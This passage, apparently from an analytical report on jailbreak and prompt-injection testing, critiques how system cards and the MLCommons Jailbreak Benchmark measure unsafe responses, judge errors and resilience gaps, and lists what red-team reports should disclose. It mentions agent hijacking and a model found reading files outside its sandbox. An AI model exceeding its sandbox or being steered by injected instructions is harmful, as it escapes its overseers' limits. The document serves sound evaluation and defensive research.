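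Filtering can also favour a new model. If the developer chooses the prompts using older models' results, the test keeps every prompt those models failed but misses any new failures on the 700 removed prompts. The developer can check for this by running the new model on a random sample of the removed prompts.

One of the models in that card, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored lower than its predecessor, and OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader. The card doesn't give a count of these errors for each model, so readers can't correct the comparison.

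Summaries can also give a better impression than the detailed results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises Anthropic's June card for this. The card disclosed weaker protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and poorer handling of self-harm risks, but it gave these results little prominence under a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern common to the leading developers.

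The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave more detail in its 2025 report on agent hijacking, which includes success rates for one attempt and for 25 and separates the results by malicious task. The report covers only five such tasks, however, so its results are weak evidence about any others.

### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how a jailbreak test can go wrong. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, sent 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, to eight open models, then rewrote the requests using known jailbreaks and sent them again. A panel of AI judges gave each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treated the harm as acceptable and one for whether it helped someone cause it. For most kinds of harm, a response counted as unsafe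 if either score was 2.

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. Maple and colleagues call the difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

| Question | What the benchmark's report states |
|---|---|
| Goals | 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm |
| Phrasings | One wording of each seed prompt before the jailbreaks transform it |
| Attacks | Twelve fixed, single-turn attacks, of which the results include 11; names withheld |
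| Number of attack prompts | Not stated |
| Responses per prompt | Not stated |
| Repeated runs | Not stated |
| Sampling settings | The same with and without the jailbreak; values not stated |
| Check of the judges | 859 human-labelled responses |
| Confidence interval | None |

A reader can work out some of the missing counts from the percentages. Every baseline percentage is a multiple of 1/192, and 24 prompts sent to eight models make 192 responses, which suggests that each model responded to each prompt once. The 1.56% for violent crimes is therefore 3 unsafe responses out of 192, and the overall 11.08% is 234 out of 2,112.

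These counts still aren't enough to calculate the uncertainty. If the prompts were a random sample and the eight models' responses to a prompt were independent, the overall baseline would have a standard error of 0.7 points. If all eight models always did the same thing on a given prompt, it would be 1.9 points. With the results for each prompt, one could calculate where the standard error falls between these values.

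The way the prompts were selected probably affected the result, though. Maple and colleagues first sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew at least two unsafe responses. Among these, they favoured the prompts that most models handled safely. Every seed prompt therefore had an unsafe rate of at least 16.7% (2 out of 12) in the screening, but the average rate in the benchmark was 11.08%, and only 1.56% for violent crimes. The eight models in the benchmark may be safer than the 12 used for screening, but some of the unsafe responses in the screening were probably due to chance or judge errors that didn't recur.

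The 7.57-point gap therefore describes prompts that most models refuse without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks had plenty of room to raise the rate. Sexual content had the highest baseline, at 20.31%, and was the only category in which the jailbreaks lowered the rate, by 2.64 points. If the prompts are treated as a sample, that baseline has a standard error of at least 2.9 points, so the drop may well be due to chance.

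### Judge errors that don't fit the results

Maple and colleagues report that their judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses in the human-labelled set and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had chosen the judges to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to produce more false alarms.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would give even a perfectly safe model a measured rate of 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% that Maple and colleagues measured under attack. Putting their figures into the usual correction formula gives true rates of −59% without jailbreaks and −42% with them.

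The labelled responses probably differ from those in the benchmark. They came from only 15 seed prompts and 10 jailbreaks, with none from two jailbreaks added to the benchmark later, and may have included fewer of the clear refusals that any judge can recognise. The false-alarm rate in the benchmark is therefore unknown. If the 16.4% miss rate applies, the true unsafe rate under attack could be from zero, if every flag was a false alarm, to 22.3%, if none was.

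False alarms could also create a resilience gap where none exists. Jailbreaks often produce output that is harder to judge, such as encoded text or stories. Suppose that 10% of responses are truly unsafe both with and without jailbreaks, and that the judges wrongly flag 2% of safe responses to plain requests but 10% of safe responses to jailbreaks. With a miss rate of 16.4%, the measured rates would be 10.2% and 17.4%, close to the published figures, even though the jailbreaks had no effect. False alarms could explain a good part of the average gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap averaged about 21 points on the three smallest models and false-alarm rates would have to differ far more to produce that.

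To reduce the influence of judge errors, Maple and colleagues grade each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. A ratio of 3 or more earns the grade "Poor", and one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good". However, false alarms push the ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference model has a true unsafe rate of 2% and another model has 8%, so the true ratio is 4. With a miss rate of 16.4% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on both models, the measured rates are 11.5% and 15.9%. The ratio drops to 1.4, and the second model is graded "Good" instead of "Poor". Maple and colleagues consider the judges stable enough for relative grades, but stable judges can still produce this error every time.

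The average gap also depends heavily on which models took part. It was about 21 points for the three small models and 7.57 for all eight, so the five large models must have averaged about zero. Three of them, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses with jailbreaks than without. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judges may have misread the responses. The data can't show which explanation is correct.

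Maple and colleagues selected ten models but lost two when the hosting company changed its service. If both had been small models with gaps like those of the other three small models, the average gap would have been about 10 points instead of 7.57.

### Why a G-study needs repetition

Maple and colleagues use generalizability theory to explain the benchmark's purpose. They call the benchmark a design study, "a first run that estimates how much variance each element contributes". The theory's usual term for such a run is a G-study, not a D-study.

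However, they don't publish any variance components, and some would be impossible to estimate from this design. With one response per prompt and model, a tester can't tell whether a difference comes from the target's sampling or from some prompts working better against particular models. The human labels have a similar problem, because one person labelled all but 40 of the responses. Nine people labelled those 40 and agreed closely on whether each was unsafe (0.88 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement).

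They plan to use more seed prompts in the next version, partly because 24 per category is the smallest sample in the pipeline and the easiest to enlarge. But without variance components, it is unclear how much this would help. If the choice of judges matters more than the choice of prompts, most of the error would remain.

The benchmark can estimate how much results vary with prompts, jailbreaks, models and judges. It can't estimate how much they vary with an adaptive attacker's choices, because its attacks are fixed single-turn prompts. A tester using Petri would still need a pilot with repeated campaigns to estimate that variation.

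### Repeats in research papers

Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published success rates of some jailbreaks. They suggest several reasons. Some researchers count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require a response that achieves the harmful goal. Many of the original tests also used older models, and a jailbreak tuned to one model may not work on others. Chance in a single run is another possible reason, but nobody can assess it without knowing how much the original result varied.

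Papers differ widely in what they repeat. Of those discussed earlier, *AMT-X* includes three runs of the whole test, Jin and colleagues repeated only some of their cases, and Bhatt and colleagues used several seeds in one comparison but a single seed in most of their other experiments. "We repeated the experiment" may therefore refer to the whole test, a subset or one condition, though we can't tell from these examples what is typical of the field.

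The choice of settings deserves as much attention as repetition. For each jailbreak, Maple and colleagues tried several documented configurations on about 15 development prompts and chose those that worked best. They then measured the results on different prompts, which avoids the bias of reporting the best of many tries. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the three models used to choose the configurations, was also one of the eight targets and had helped generate one of the attacks. Maple and colleagues discovered its role in generating the attack only after running the benchmark. They disclosed both overlaps and warned that the gap for this model may be too large.

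### Official guidance

The US agency NIST has written two documents on the statistics of AI tests. The first, AI 800-2, covers how to plan, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's main advice.

According to the draft, results can vary because the model may answer differently each time and because the tester might have chosen other test items. Running more trials per item reduces uncertainty but costs more. The draft also warns that a standard analysis may not account for prompt format or conditions in the task environment. It suggests that testers consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

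Researchers at Princeton University ran each task five times in a study of 14 models. They think repeated trials should be a basic requirement rather than optional. Repeated trials show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks, and such failures are easier to fix because developers know where to look.

Published red-team results mainly concern the reliability of the target agent, which is different from the reliability of the test. A target that complies with a harmful request half the time is inconsistent, but a tester with enough trials can measure that 50% rate precisely. Both kinds of reliability matter in a red-team report, because the developer wants to know whether a weakness appears every time and the reader wants to know whether another team would measure the same rate.

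The second document, AI 800-3, explains how to calculate the uncertainty. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST points out that this gives a valid interval for a larger population of similar questions but too wide an interval for the test's own questions. NIST asks testers to state which set of questions their claim covers and to disclose the assumptions of their statistical model.

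Both documents focus on fixed sets of test items, so neither is a full guide to adaptive attackers. A tester can still apply much of their advice by treating each goal as an item and each independent campaign as a trial. The variation between trials then includes the attacker's choices, the target's replies and any inconsistency in the judge. This gives a reasonable interval for one attacker, one phrasing per goal and one judge, but it doesn't cover a change to any of the three.

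### How much a report should disclose

Repeated tests cost money, and developers have little time for them. A tester who spends a month on replays may finish shortly before a new model makes the results obsolete. Anthropic's September models had successors ten weeks later, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra under an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra.

This is a good argument against requiring a large G-study for every release, but a weak reason to leave out how many campaigns the tester ran, since the tester already has that number and can report it in one line. A developer that publishes an addendum for an updated model can also easily mark which tests it repeated and which results it carried over from the earlier model.

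Secrecy is a more serious concern. A published attack can help people misuse a model, and nobody can recall the weights of an open model to fix it. Developers can also train new models on published prompts, which would raise the score without making the models much safer. Maple and colleagues therefore withhold the attack prompts, attack names and code, and keep the full records for authorised auditors. They also withhold the names of the judge models, because developers could tune their models to get better scores from them.

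Testers can still publish the number of prompts, the scoring rules and the judges' error rates. They can usually list successes per goal under labels such as "goal 17", which reveal nothing about the attack. If even the pattern of successes is sensitive, they can publish the variance components or standard errors calculated from it. Readers then have to trust the calculation, but an auditor with access to the records can check it.

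Maple and colleagues decided not to publish each model's results by harm category until they can give margins of error. A member organisation had proposed this rule because the results are so sensitive. They argue that any margin calculated now would reflect sampling variation but not the judges' errors. The caution makes sense because, with 24 prompts per category, a model with no unsafe baseline responses in a category could still have a true unsafe rate of up to 11.7%, even with perfect judges.

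The same reasoning ought to apply to the results they did publish. Their overall grades and resilience gaps for named models also lack margins, and readers are likely to use those figures to compare products. A margin for sampling variation alone would have been useful if it were labelled as such and shown next to the judges' error rates. Leaving it out doesn't make readers more cautious, because a figure such as 18.65% with no margin looks accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point.

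When a test is meant only to find problems, a short report is enough for a finding such as the outside partner's discovery that Mythos 5.1 could read files outside its sandbox. The developer needs to report more detail if it also uses the test to conclude that the model is safer than its predecessor or that serious attacks are rare.

Red-team reports should always publish the counts behind rates, comparisons and clean results. Extra runs are worthwhile mainly when a verdict is close or has serious consequences.

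### What readers need to recompute the uncertainty

Suppose a report gives a success rate of 20%, based on 100 successes in 500 campaigns on 50 goals. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points if the campaigns were independent, but 5.7 points if attacks always succeeded on ten of the goals and never on the other forty. A reader can't tell from these totals which figure is right.

Publishing the number of successes on each goal solves this. The reader can then calculate a success rate for each goal, take the standard deviation of those 50 rates and divide it by √50 to get the standard error of the average. If the goals are a random sample and each has its own phrasings, this standard error includes the variation from goals, phrasings, campaigns and the target's sampling. It doesn't include consistent judge errors or anything that affected the whole run.

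For readers to do this and judge what the result covers, a report should state:

- what counts as a success, including the judge's cut-off, the number of attempts allowed per goal and the turn limit;
- how the tester chose the goals, and how many goals, phrasings per goal, campaigns per phrasing, replays per campaign and complete runs there were;
- the number of successes and campaigns for each goal, under anonymous labels if necessary, or the variance components if these counts are too sensitive;
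- the versions and settings of the attacker, target and judge, the information the attacker received, and the dates of the runs;
- how many human-labelled transcripts the tester used to check the judge, how the tester selected them, and the numbers of misses and false alarms for each target;
- every configuration and run the tester tried, the rule for stopping, and how the tester counted refusals by the attacker, failed calls and missing campaigns;
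- which sources of variation the confidence interval includes, and whether the claim is about these goals only or about others like them.
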